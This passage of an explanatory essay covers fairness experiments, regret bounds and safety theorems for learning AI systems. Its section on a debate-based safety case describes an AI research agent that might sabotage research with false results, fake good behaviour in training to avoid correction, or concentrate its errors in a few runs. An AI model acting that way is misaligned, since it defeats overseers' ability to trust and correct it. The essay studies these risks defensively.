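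The group then discussed the rules for about 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. The students did not know which distributions were available or which class they would draw. If the students agreed unanimously on a rule, the experimenters picked a distribution that fitted it. Otherwise, the experimenters picked one at random.

Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, 63 (78%) chose a floor, ten chose the highest average, seven limited the gap, and one chose the highest floor. Many students explained that they wanted everyone to have the basics but did not want to remove the incentive to work. Seven Warsaw groups failed to agree, but the experimenters there had asked for a vote after five minutes. All 76 groups that had to be unanimous and had no such time limit agreed.

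Although their choices were unanimous, 56 of those 76 groups had at least one member who privately preferred a different rule. The floors they chose ranged from $2,000 to $24,000, averaging around $11,000 at the North American universities and nearly $20,000 in Warsaw. The students' attitudes to redistribution explained 44% of the variation in these amounts, though their backgrounds did not predict which rule their group chose. The groups agreed much more on having a floor than on its level, so the results give developers some evidence that people would accept a floor but little help in deciding how high to set it.

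Frohlich and Oppenheimer also varied the framing. Some groups divided losses from a $40 credit instead of gains, some practised with wider gaps between rich and poor, and some read instructions that never mentioned justice. None of these changes significantly altered the average floor, but each comparison had only three to seven groups per side, so it could have detected only a large effect.

An income floor also differs from a cap on each user's risk. Every student had the same chance of drawing each income class, so the groups decided how bad the worst outcome could be but didn't have to decide whether some people should face more risk than others. Policies A and B have the same worst outcome, so a student who wanted an income floor could still prefer B for its lower average risk.

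### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, asked people to choose a principle for an AI system. They recruited 2,508 UK residents online and analysed the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four players harvesting trees in fields that ranged from sparse to dense, and expected a bonus that rose with their harvest. An AI assistant would add to some players' harvests, and the participant chose whether it should collect as many trees as possible by helping players in the dense fields, or help the players who started out most disadvantaged. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, while a control group already knew.

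The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of an answer in the two groups. For example, if 40% of the control group chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 63% did so behind the veil.

| Study | People analysed | Odds ratio for choosing to help the worst-off | Odds ratio for keeping a choice that had become costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | 209 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
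| 2. Larger repeat | 776 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3. Played as a video game | 707 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4. Participants knew the other players were bots | 213 | 4.5 | no significant difference |
| 5. Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 196 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The two large studies are the best guide to the size of the effect. The first study's ratio of 9.3 has a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6. The fifth study suggests that wording matters, since its participants saw the same charts of who would get what but no description of the principles.

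The last column shows whether people kept their choices once they knew their position. After the harvest, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The analysis covered people whose principle had helped them the first time but would not help them in their new field. In study 2, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept that principle, compared with 30% in the control group. Among those who had chosen the largest total harvest, only 29% in the veil group and 33% in the control group kept theirs. Choosing behind the veil made people more likely to keep the principle of helping the worst-off, but not the alternative. The extra round was hypothetical, so keeping a principle had no real consequences for participants. The researchers also had to exclude 421 of the 707 people in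 study 3 from this analysis because their harvests had not matched the expected ranking of the fields.

Weidinger and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to concern for fairness. In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But participants gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just decided to help the disadvantaged is likely to describe the decision as fair. The effect also appeared in study 4, where the only other players were bots. This suggests that some participants were protecting themselves, although the result was only just statistically significant.

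Most of Weidinger and colleagues' participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, whereas only one of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's 81 groups chose the highest floor. The difference is probably due largely to the options offered. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, so anyone who wanted a decent minimum and then a high average had to choose one or the other. They recommend testing such mixed principles. Their assistant also only handed out extra trees, so neither principle left anyone worse off than having no assistant. People who accept an unequal share of a bonus may not accept an update that makes a few users worse off than before.

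### Whether many small harms can outweigh a death

*How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?* (Luptakova and Voorhoeve, 2023) directly examines whether enough small harms can outweigh a serious one. Luptakova and Voorhoeve surveyed UK residents about three illnesses: a nail disease that causes minor discomfort, paraplegia, and a fatal autoimmune disorder. They analysed the answers of the 389 people who ranked the illnesses in that order, from least to most severe.

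Respondents advised a health service that could fund only one of two programmes, one curing 100 people of a fatal disorder and the other curing 100 people of a different condition. Those who chose the first programme then said how many people the second would have to cure for the two to be equally good, or that no number would be enough. When the other condition was a nail disease, 71% of respondents said no number would be enough, compared with 13% when it was paraplegia.

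Respondents can be classified by which general principle, if any, their two answers fit. Under the classification that counts the most people as consistent, about a third fitted limited aggregation, in which enough cases of paraplegia, but no number of cases of nail disease, can outweigh deaths. 12% always put lives first, and 12% let enough cases of either lesser condition outweigh deaths. The other 44% fitted none of these principles, mostly because they gave equal priority to curing 100 people of paraplegia and curing 100 people of the fatal disorder.

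Limited aggregation was therefore the most common consistent view, but only a minority held it. Most respondents would have supported the narrower commitment that minor benefits never justify a death. According to Luptakova and Voorhoeve, the Dutch authority that sets health priorities already has a rule of this kind. Under that rule, ailments that deprive a patient of less than a tenth of a year of healthy life annually have no claim on money that could instead save lives.

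Earlier surveys found a similar pattern. In a 2007 survey that Luptakova and Voorhoeve review, Damschroder and colleagues asked 827 Americans whether they would cure ten people of quadriplegia or a larger number of people of a lesser condition. Forty percent would cure the ten over any number of people with a paralysed foot, up to a million, but only 7% would do so when the lesser condition was paraplegia.

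Damschroder and colleagues also found that wording had a large effect on whether people gave priority to the sicker of two equally large groups. When asked which group would benefit more, 43% of respondents refused to rank one above the other, compared with only 12% when reminded that the group not chosen would go untreated. Luptakova and Voorhoeve told some respondents that the health service already covered the fatal disorder. More of these respondents said that no number of lesser cures would be enough, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for age, health and other characteristics.

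The order of the options can also change people's answers about AI. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) asked 1,789 US adults to choose between pairs of values for AI systems, such as safety and helpfulness, and presented each pair twice with the order reversed. About a fifth of the choices changed. Participants took nine seconds longer on the pairs where their choice changed, which the paper interprets as indifference rather than carelessness. A developer who asks users about such trade-offs should therefore repeat each question in a different form before treating the answers as firm preferences.

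### AI agents in place of people

Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated the income experiment with groups of AI agents. The agents also favoured the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum, and agreed on it even more often than people did. But their judgments varied significantly with the language model used and the language in which their personas were written.

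These agents are poor substitutes for users. Their models were probably trained on discussions of Rawls, and perhaps on accounts of the original experiment, so their agreement is not independent evidence for the floor. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, is more hopeful, and suggests that a language model might offer a "view from everywhere" because it represents many people's perspectives but has no social position of its own. Neuman also warns that the model might only average the opinions in its training text, or repeat language that its training rewarded. The sensitivity that Deck and colleagues found gives that warning some support.

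### From small payments to rare and serious harms

These experiments involved small sums of money. In the practice problem above, the lowest class earned $1.20 under the distribution with the highest average and $1.50 under the one with the highest floor. Weidinger and colleagues offered a harvest bonus of at most £1.50 and paid it in full to everyone. The probabilities were large. Each student drew one of only five income classes, and participants in the tree-harvesting studies had a one in four chance of getting each field. The survey by Luptakova and Voorhoeve covered much more serious harms, but its questions were hypothetical and every outcome was certain.

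AI safety commitments often have to deal with very small chances of severe harm, such as a one-in-a-million risk of death. Researchers cannot easily recreate such risks with real incentives. A one-in-a-million chance of losing £1.50 has an expected cost of 0.00015 pence, which is too little to make participants think carefully, and exposing them to a serious harm would be unethical. *How robust are value judgements of health inequality aversion* (2017) raises the related concern that surveys on health inequality typically use abstract scenarios with unrealistically large effects.

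Choices at large probabilities do not show what people would choose at tiny ones. Someone who insists on protection against a one in four chance of a poor harvest might accept a very small risk of death for the convenience of driving, while someone else might refuse any avoidable risk of death, however small. Expected utility theory would let researchers extrapolate from one case to the other, but Harsanyi's critics dispute, among other things, whether society should follow that theory.

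Scholars also disagree about how much moral weight such choices carry. Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that a principle has some claim to ethical validity if people with different backgrounds agree on it while ignorant of their own interests. Neuman treats preferences as evidence but not as the final standard, because they may rest on misinformation or on adaptation to oppressive conditions. Neuman also doubts that an experimenter can make people impartial by withholding information, since a wealthy person behind the veil still has a lifetime's experience of wealth. The floor amounts support that doubt, because they depended heavily on students' prior attitudes.

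Public agreement can still matter for legitimacy. Luptakova and Voorhoeve argue that the legitimacy of bodies that set health priorities depends partly on whether the public finds their principles reasonable. The same could be said of a developer whose updates affect millions of people. But a survey that reports majority support aggregates people's preferences, while a contractualist would ask whether each person could accept the commitment, including the few who would bear most of the risk.

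## Theorems that bound average error while a system learns

The students in the income experiments could demand a floor because the experimenters controlled the payouts. A developer whose system learns from its users has less control, because the developer cannot know in advance what the system will learn or what mistakes it will make while learning. Learning theory offers a partial substitute for a floor in the form of theorems that bound a system's total error over the whole learning period. These theorems give aggregate guarantees. The best-known ones bound regret, which is the system's total shortfall against a comparison policy.

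### Why regret grows only with the square root of time

Suppose a system handles T interactions, or rounds, one after another. Let wₜ be its weights in round t, and let the loss ℓₜ(w) measure how badly that round would go with weights w. The regret is

R_T = Σₜ ℓₜ(wₜ) − min_w Σₜ ℓₜ(w)

The first sum is the loss that users incur, and the second is the loss they would have incurred under the fixed weights that, in hindsight, were best over the whole period. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

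The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves such a bound for online gradient descent, a simple relative of the methods that train neural networks. After each round, the algorithm computes the gradient gₜ, the direction in which that round's loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, with step size η. If the new weights fall outside the permitted set, the algorithm moves them to the nearest permitted point. Let D be the greatest distance between two permitted settings of the weights, G the greatest length of a gradient, and w* the best fixed setting. The proof for a constant step size runs as follows.

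1. The losses are convex, which means that their curves bend upwards like a bowl. The gradient at wₜ therefore limits how much better w* could have done: ℓₜ(wₜ) − ℓₜ(w*) ≤ gₜ · (wₜ − w*).
2. Each update changes the squared distance to w* in a predictable way: ‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − w*‖² − 2η gₜ · (wₜ − w*) + η²G². A round in which the system does much worse than w* thus pulls the weights towards w*.
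3. Rearranging this and adding up all the rounds makes the intermediate distances cancel, which leaves R_T ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.
4. A small step makes the first term large because the system adapts slowly. A large step makes the second term large because the system overreacts to every round. The best compromise is η = D/(G√T), which gives R_T ≤ DG√T.

The developer must know T in advance to choose that step. The textbook's version shrinks the step each round, which removes this requirement but raises the bound to 1.5·DG√T.

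Requiring convex losses limits where the theorem applies. Convexity holds for many models that predict from a weighted sum of features, which *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) describes as an important special case. The losses must also be bounded because otherwise, as the textbook explains, an adversary could make the first loss so large that the algorithm never recovers. The theorem therefore assumes that no mistake is irreparable, and irreparable mistakes need separate theorems. It also assumes that the algorithm learns the whole loss function after each round, including how other settings of the weights would have done, whereas a chatbot receives at most one user's reaction to the one response it gave.

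In return, the theorem assumes nothing about where the losses come from. They can change from round to round, and an adversary can even choose them. No algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than √T in the worst case. Suppose a coin toss decides in each round which of two options is bad. Any choice made before the toss does equally well on average, but over T tosses one option will usually come out ahead by around √T, and regret compares the algorithm with that option. This regret is due to luck, and no policy that has to choose before each toss could have avoided it. So a positive regret does not prove that the system treated anyone worse than it should have.

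### Where the regret can fall

If the constants are set to one, so that the largest possible regret in a single round is also one, the bound on total regret after 100 million interactions is 10,000, an average of 0.0001 per interaction. Like any aggregate guarantee, this one doesn't limit how the regret is distributed among users. If a million people have 100 interactions each, the bound would still hold if every interaction went as badly as possible for 100 of them and everyone else did as well as under the best fixed policy.

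Even more people could be harmed, because regret is a net total. If the system adapts well and beats the fixed policy by 0.001 in each of the other users' interactions, those gains offset about 100,000 units of loss elsewhere. Nearly 1,100 people could then have the worst possible outcome every time. Regret by definition offsets some people's losses with other people's gains, which is the sort of trade that Scanlon's World Cup example was meant to rule out.

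The comparison policy is a separate problem because it is the policy with the lowest total loss. Between policies A and B, it would be B, so a system that followed B from the first day would have no regret.

*Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial remedy. Its algorithm limits regret for every group on a list at once, measuring each group's regret against the policy that would have been best for that group. It runs a separate learner for each group and uses a second algorithm to choose which learner's recommendation to follow in each round. The groups can overlap, as women and smokers do. In a test on predicting medical costs, the algorithm had consistently lower regret than ordinary online regression across groups defined by age, sex and smoking.

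The bound is weak if each user is listed as a group of one. For a group with n interactions on a list of m groups, it adds a term of order √(n log m) to the regret of that group's own learner. With constants of one, a group with 10 million interactions on a list of 100 groups has an average regret of at most about 1 in 1,000. A single user with 100 interactions on a list of a million users has a total regret of at most about 47 out of a possible 100. One person provides too little data for a guarantee of this form to protect them, however many other people use the system.

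### Early users pay for later ones

A √T bound also grows fastest early on. It reaches half its final value after a quarter of the rounds, because √(T/4) is half of √T. If regret follows the bound, the first 25 million of 100 million interactions add 5,000 units of regret and the last 25 million add about 1,340. An interaction in the first quarter therefore adds nearly four times as much regret, on average, as one in the last.

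Faster learning puts a larger share of the regret on early users. When the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, the textbook's bound grows with the logarithm of T. With constants of one, total regret over 100 million rounds is then below 10 instead of 10,000, but the bound allows half of that regret in the first 6,000 or so rounds. A developer who reports only the average would show a great improvement and conceal that the remaining regret falls mostly on the earliest users, who benefit from the later improvement only if they keep using the system.

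Some of this loss is deliberate. A system that sees only the result of the option it chose must sometimes try one that looks worse, to find out whether it is. Learning theorists call this exploration. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) treats it as a burden that future users impose on the current user, who would always prefer the option that looks best now.

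An example about driving directions shows how unevenly regret can fall across users. Two bridges lead to the same destination, and the system does not know which is faster. Ninety-five percent of drivers can reach only the top bridge. Of the remaining 5%, most can reach only the bottom bridge, and one in twenty can use either. Only the drivers with a choice, 1 in 400 of all users, can be sent the wrong way, so they bear all the regret. A standard algorithm that favours uncertain options learns a great deal about the top bridge from the majority, so it sends these drivers over the bottom one to learn more. If the top bridge is better, their regret is of order √T, but it would have stayed below a constant if the algorithm had served only the minority. If the bottom bridge is better, the majority's presence helps them instead. When the two cases are equally likely, every algorithm has regret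 of order √T.

The losses in this example are tiny because Raghavan and colleagues set the difference between the bridges at 1/√T, where T is the number of trips. With 100 million trips, no driver loses more than 1/10,000 of the reward scale on any trip. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the example somewhat pathological, because the majority's harm to the minority disappears if the difference stays fixed as the number of trips grows. The example shows that extra data can make a minority worse off, but not that the harm is serious.

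Baek and Farias find a more persistent problem. They prove that, under broad conditions, every policy that minimises total regret in the long run leaves at least one group gaining nothing from sharing data with the others. Suppose two groups of patients can both take drug 1, which works for 50% of people, but the doctors do not yet know how good it is. The first group's only alternative works for 60% and the second group's for 80%. Trying drug 1 therefore lowers a patient's chance of successful treatment by 10 percentage points in the first group and 30 in the second, so total regret is lowest if the first group, which has the worse alternative, does all the testing. The second group then benefits from the results without doing any of the testing, while the first group gains nothing from sharing data.

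They also construct policies that divide the benefit of shared data more evenly. In a case study on dosing warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can vary tenfold between patients, the fairer policy balanced the gains across racial and age groups while increasing total regret only slightly.

*Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) draws on three principles from research ethics: respect for users' autonomy, minimal risk, and a fair distribution of risk. In the drug example, the last two conflict if minimal risk means minimal total risk. Bird and colleagues consider these questions urgent because autonomous experiments could affect transport and healthcare, which people cannot easily stop using.

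Exploration is sometimes unnecessary. Raghavan and colleagues prove that if users' circumstances vary enough, an algorithm that always takes the option that looks best learns nearly as fast as any other, and the majority's negative effect on the minority essentially vanishes. Users then don't have to accept an apparently worse option for someone else's sake, but they can still receive a bad one by mistake, as Cursor's users did when Composer learned to emit broken calls.

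### Christiano's low-stakes setting

If no single error matters much, a guarantee about the average may be all a developer needs. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a low-stakes setting as one where we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. He wanted to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from the problem of preventing rare disasters.

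The formal version compares the system with an aligned one, which does what its developers intend. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of everything that follows if the system gives output y at step t and behaves as an aligned system would from then on. Then ρ is the most that a single decision can change this value, and k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. The goal, which Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, adopt for their own argument, is a total value within

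O(ρk√T)

of what an aligned system would have achieved. The product ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before retraining corrects it, so the bound means something only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

The argument for the bound starts with a system that makes every decision as an aligned system would, then replaces those decisions one at a time with the actual ones. Each replacement lowers the value by Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ), where y*ₜ is the aligned output and yₜ the actual one, and these amounts add up to the total shortfall. Training on an accurate estimate of Uₜ therefore reduces the problem to limiting regret, with losses on a scale set by ρ. Long-term consequences need no separate treatment because Uₜ already includes them.

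This also makes distribution shift, a change in the inputs a system receives, tolerable. A system may handle a new kind of request badly for a while, but retraining on those requests improves it, and if each decision is minor, the total harm during adaptation is minor too. The developer does not have to anticipate every difficult case before release. However, the people who send the first such requests still get bad responses, and if a problem is rare enough, the new training data will contain few examples of it.

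The delay k, measured in decisions, can be large. At the traffic and update times that Cursor reported for its Tab model, it was at least 25 million. If one suggestion in a million did some harm, at least 25 people would suffer it before the next version arrived. Taken literally, the bound ρk√T is no better than the trivial limit ρT until T exceeds k², which would take over 4,000 years at Tab's rate. Treating each update cycle as one big round gives a tighter bound of order ρ√(kT), but even that takes a year to fall to about 1.3% of the worst possible total.

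Christiano points out that even when each decision is low-stakes, the world could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people do not understand. The bound does not protect against this if the training objective does not capture the damage, because the argument assumes that the objective measures the true value of each decision.

The proof also fails for neural networks. Their loss is not a convex function of the weights, so the first step of the derivation above no longer holds. The gradient doesn't limit how much better another setting of the weights could be, and training can settle on weights that are far from the best. Christiano argues that this matters less than it seems, because failing to find the best model hinders aligned and misaligned models alike, and the relevant comparison is with the best model that training can find. This is a reasonable expectation, but it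 has not been proved.

*Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (2021) proves a bound for deep networks that have extremely wide layers and whose weights stay close to their starting values. To guarantee an average regret of ε, the theorem requires on the order of 1/ε² rounds and a width on the order of 1/ε⁶. If the constants are one, an ε of 1 in 10,000 requires 100 million rounds and layers 10²⁴ units wide. The layers of large language models are typically thousands or tens of thousands of units wide, so the theorem does not give developers of those models a usable bound.

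### A safety case that depends on low stakes

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, show how a developer might use such a bound in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their safety case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

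Because the agent may be more capable than the people checking it, the developers train it through debate. Two AI debaters argue over whether an answer is correct, a simulated human judge decides who won, and training rewards them accordingly. The safety case has to establish four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by changing its policy.
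2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, during deployment.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The third claim involves learning from deployment. Debate evaluates every answer and action during use, and the developers retrain the system every k steps with the same reward they used in training. If new kinds of question make the system less honest, or if it behaved well in training only to avoid correction, it now faces the same pressure towards correct answers as it did in training. The finished paper gets a stricter check, and the developers use the paper only if it survives n separate debates.

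Continued training cannot remove errors that the debates fail to catch. Buhl and colleagues give a version of the regret bound that includes them:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The second term grows in proportion to T. If ρ and k are one and ε′ is 1 in 1,000, then after 100 million decisions the first term is 10,000 and the second is 100,000. The system's average shortfall need not fall below ρε′, however long it runs.

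The fourth claim therefore has to show that the setting can absorb the remaining errors. Buhl and colleagues make the cautious assumption that the agent uses each error to do as much damage as possible, and argue that successful sabotage would take at least Z bad actions. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1%, and Z is 50. An average run then has ten bad actions, too few for sabotage. But the average would be the same if one run in five had 50 bad actions and the others had none, so a limit on the average error rate doesn't rule out sabotage. Frequent retraining and resetting the data centre are meant to make it difficult for the agent to coordinate its errors in this way, although Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

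They say that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". The largest gap is in the first claim, because nobody knows how to guarantee that a model has not avoided trying certain strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. In a high-stakes setting, the third and fourth claims fail because a few errors could cause a disaster before retraining had any effect.

### Low stakes for the company and high stakes for the user

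Whether a consumer product counts as low-stakes depends on whose stakes ρ measures. One bad response is a negligible part of a company's 100 million interactions. Even if a response contributes to someone's death, that loss is small next to the product's combined value to a million users, so a developer who adds up value across people could call the setting low-stakes. But the person who dies loses everything, and retraining the model the next day cannot undo that.

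The bound becomes weak once a single decision can do serious harm. If one unit of loss is one seriously injured person, a total regret of 10,000 over 100 million interactions allows 10,000 more injuries than under the best fixed policy. Among a million users, that is an average extra risk of up to 1% each, a hundred times the risk under policy A. The actual number of injuries may be lower, but the theorem does not rule out that many, so even a developer who cares only about the total would need other evidence.

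A per-user version of the low-stakes condition would compare the damage one person could suffer before a correction with what that person has at stake. Many interactions meet this condition. A poor code suggestion wastes a few seconds of a programmer's time, and someone who receives several in a row can turn the feature off. A chatbot's reply to a person considering suicide fails the condition even if that person never uses the system again. The same chatbot may have both kinds of conversation within a minute, so it is a mistake to call the whole product low-stakes. A developer could reasonably rely on average-case learning for the low-stakes conversations, provided it can recognise the high-stakes ones before the model replies.

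## Theorems on avoiding a single irreparable mistake

In high-stakes conversations, a low average error rate offers little protection. Suppose a system handles T interactions, each with a risk of 1/√T of causing a disaster. The average risk tends to zero as T grows, and the expected number of disasters is √T, so a regret bound of order √T permits this. But the chance of getting through every interaction without a disaster is

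(1 − 1/√T)^T ≈ e^(−√T)

With an average risk of 1% per interaction, the chance of getting through 10,000 interactions without a disaster is about e⁻¹⁰⁰. Even if the risk per interaction is 1/T, where T is the number of interactions, that chance is only about 37%. To make even one disaster unlikely, a developer has to keep the sum of the risks small, so the average risk must fall faster than 1/T as T grows.

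Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, which means that average regret tends to zero. Subconstant regret is a much stronger property because total regret also tends to zero.

An agent cannot guarantee that it will avoid an irreparable mistake through trial and error alone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example. Action a gives a reward of 1 in every round, while action b leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to guess, and if it guesses wrong it can never leave the trap. Theorems on avoiding such mistakes therefore assume that the agent has something else to rely on, such as a mentor, a safe default or prior knowledge.

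### Survival probabilities and a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. In each round t, their agent receives an input xₜ and either chooses an action yₜ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through all T rounds. If πᵐ is the mentor's policy, the regret is

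R_T = Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, πᵐ(xₜ)) − Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

Ordinary regret adds payoffs rather than multiplying them, and the two objectives can favor different choices. Payoffs of 0.5 and 0.5 over two rounds have the same sum as payoffs of 1 and 0, but the first pair gives a 25% chance of survival and the second gives none. The product is suitable when one catastrophe ends everything. A chat service continues after one user dies, so the sum is also informative there. It determines the expected number of victims, while the product gives the chance that there are none.

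A small enough total extra risk also removes the conflict between aggregate and per-user guarantees. If the mentor never errs and the total extra risk over all interactions is at most 1%, no single user's risk can exceed 1%. If the mentor can err, users also bear the mentor's own risk. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that developers should perhaps avoid applications for which no such mentor exists.

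The developer fixes the length of the run, T, in advance. As T grows, the agent's regret must tend to zero, and so must the share of rounds in which it asks for help. Regret can tend to zero even though later good behaviour cannot undo a catastrophe, because an agent set up for a longer run uses stricter settings from the start.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns entirely from the mentor, and it needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization: for some constant L and any inputs x and x′,

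|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

If the mentor's action was right for one input, using it for a similar input adds little risk, and the upper bound on that added risk shrinks as the two inputs get closer.

### Why a few questions are not always enough

These assumptions are still too weak. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent whose number of queries to the mentor grows more slowly than T, there are environments in which its regret approaches 1. In those environments, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

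The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions has no risk and the other has a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and zero at the edges. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help predict which is safe in the next. If there are many more sections than queries, the agent has to guess in most sections and is wrong about half the time. There must also be many fewer sections than rounds, because narrower sections make each mistake less risky.

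Suppose there are a million rounds, 1,000 queries, 30,000 sections and L = 1. Each wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of only 1 in 120,000, but the agent takes nearly half a million of them. These risks add up to about four, which leaves about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. A test of a few thousand interactions would probably not reveal the danger.

The positive theorem rules out such environments by requiring the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is not too rich. Two standard measures of richness apply when there are two actions. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every assignment of actions matches some policy in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner, if the adversary picks each input after seeing the learner's earlier answers and some policy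 in the class is always right.

A single-cutoff policy acts if the input is above the cutoff and holds back otherwise. The class of these policies has VC dimension 1, because no cutoff can make a policy act on the lower of two inputs and hold back on the higher. But its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep choosing inputs inside the range where the cutoff might still lie, declare each answer wrong, and repeat this in the smaller range that remains. Smoothed inputs prevent this because the adversary chooses only a probability distribution, which can make no set of inputs more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution.

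Plaut and colleagues prove that their agent meets both goals if the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or if it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are smoothed. Ordinary online learning is possible under the same conditions, so if an agent could learn a policy when mistakes are harmless, it can also learn that policy when mistakes are fatal, provided it can ask for help.

### How the algorithm works

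The algorithm begins with a finite set of policies that approximates the whole class, and gives each the same weight. It then handles each round as follows:

1. With a small probability, the agent asks the mentor as a routine check. It then lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. In other rounds, it draws a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and notes the action that this policy proposes.
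3. It finds the nearest stored input for which the mentor took the same action. If that input is too far away, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
4. If the stored input is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action.

The routine checks come from a version of Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, and limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do. The distance test limits the harm from each departure, since the mentor has taken the same action in a similar case. With n-dimensional inputs, the agent makes about T^(1/(2n+1)) mistakes over T rounds, each adding a risk of at most T^(−2/(2n+1)), leaving out constants and logarithms. The total risk is T^(−1/(2n+1)), which tends to zero as T grows. In one dimension with 100 million rounds, this means about 460 mistakes with a risk of at most 1 in 215,000 each, or 0.2% in all.

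The agent needs to know the policy class and a measure of distance between inputs, but not L or σ. The drawback is the number of queries it makes, which is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table shows both bounds for 100 million rounds, again without constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions of the input | Share of rounds with a query | Extra chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 0.2% |
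| 10 | 64% | 42% |
| 100 | 96% | 91% |

The guarantee weakens quickly because the number of examples needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions, the agent asks nearly every time and the theorem still guarantees almost nothing. These are worst-case bounds, so an actual system might do much better, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

### Actions that change what happens next

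In the 2024 model, the agent and the mentor face the same inputs, so the agent's actions cannot put it in a worse situation than the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction. Its agent acts in a Markov decision process, where each action affects the next state, the agent cannot return from some states, and nobody resets it. The agent's regret is measured against a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently. If the mentor reaches a good state and the agent falls into a trap, the agent's regret includes everything it loses from then on.

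The proof first turns an algorithm that receives the correct answer after every round into one that receives it only when it asks. It then adds the distance test, which makes the total extra risk of catastrophe tend to zero. Finally, it shows that, in general, any algorithm with this property also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. A step into a trap can reduce reward in each of the T rounds, so regret is at most about T times the total extra risk, and it grows more slowly than T if that risk tends to zero.

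Both the regret and the number of queries are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The underlying method also needs fewer queries than the 2024 version. With ten dimensions and 100 million rounds, the share of rounds with a query falls from 64% to 43%, while the bound on the extra risk of catastrophe rises only from 42% to 43%.

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm "is not ready for practical usage". It must measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to detecting every unfamiliar situation, and it must observe everything relevant about the current state. They suggest that starting with existing examples could considerably reduce the need for queries.

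### Refusing when no mentor is available

Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that it may be impractical to have a human supervisor for every deployed system. Their agent has no mentor, but it can always abstain for a reward of zero. Otherwise it follows an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy is known to be beneficial for one fully familiar input, and its reward can change only gradually as inputs become less familiar.

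Two results prove that caution is necessary and that it has limits. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If all inputs are very unfamiliar, no agent can guarantee sublinear regret, because acting even once could be disastrous and never acting could miss a benefit in every round.

The algorithm abstains on any input farther than about ln T from the familiar one. It divides closer inputs into small cells and acts in each cell until the evidence shows that acting there is harmful. For any fixed distribution of inputs, regret is sublinear, but it can be close to linear when the inputs have many dimensions or many of them are unfamiliar.

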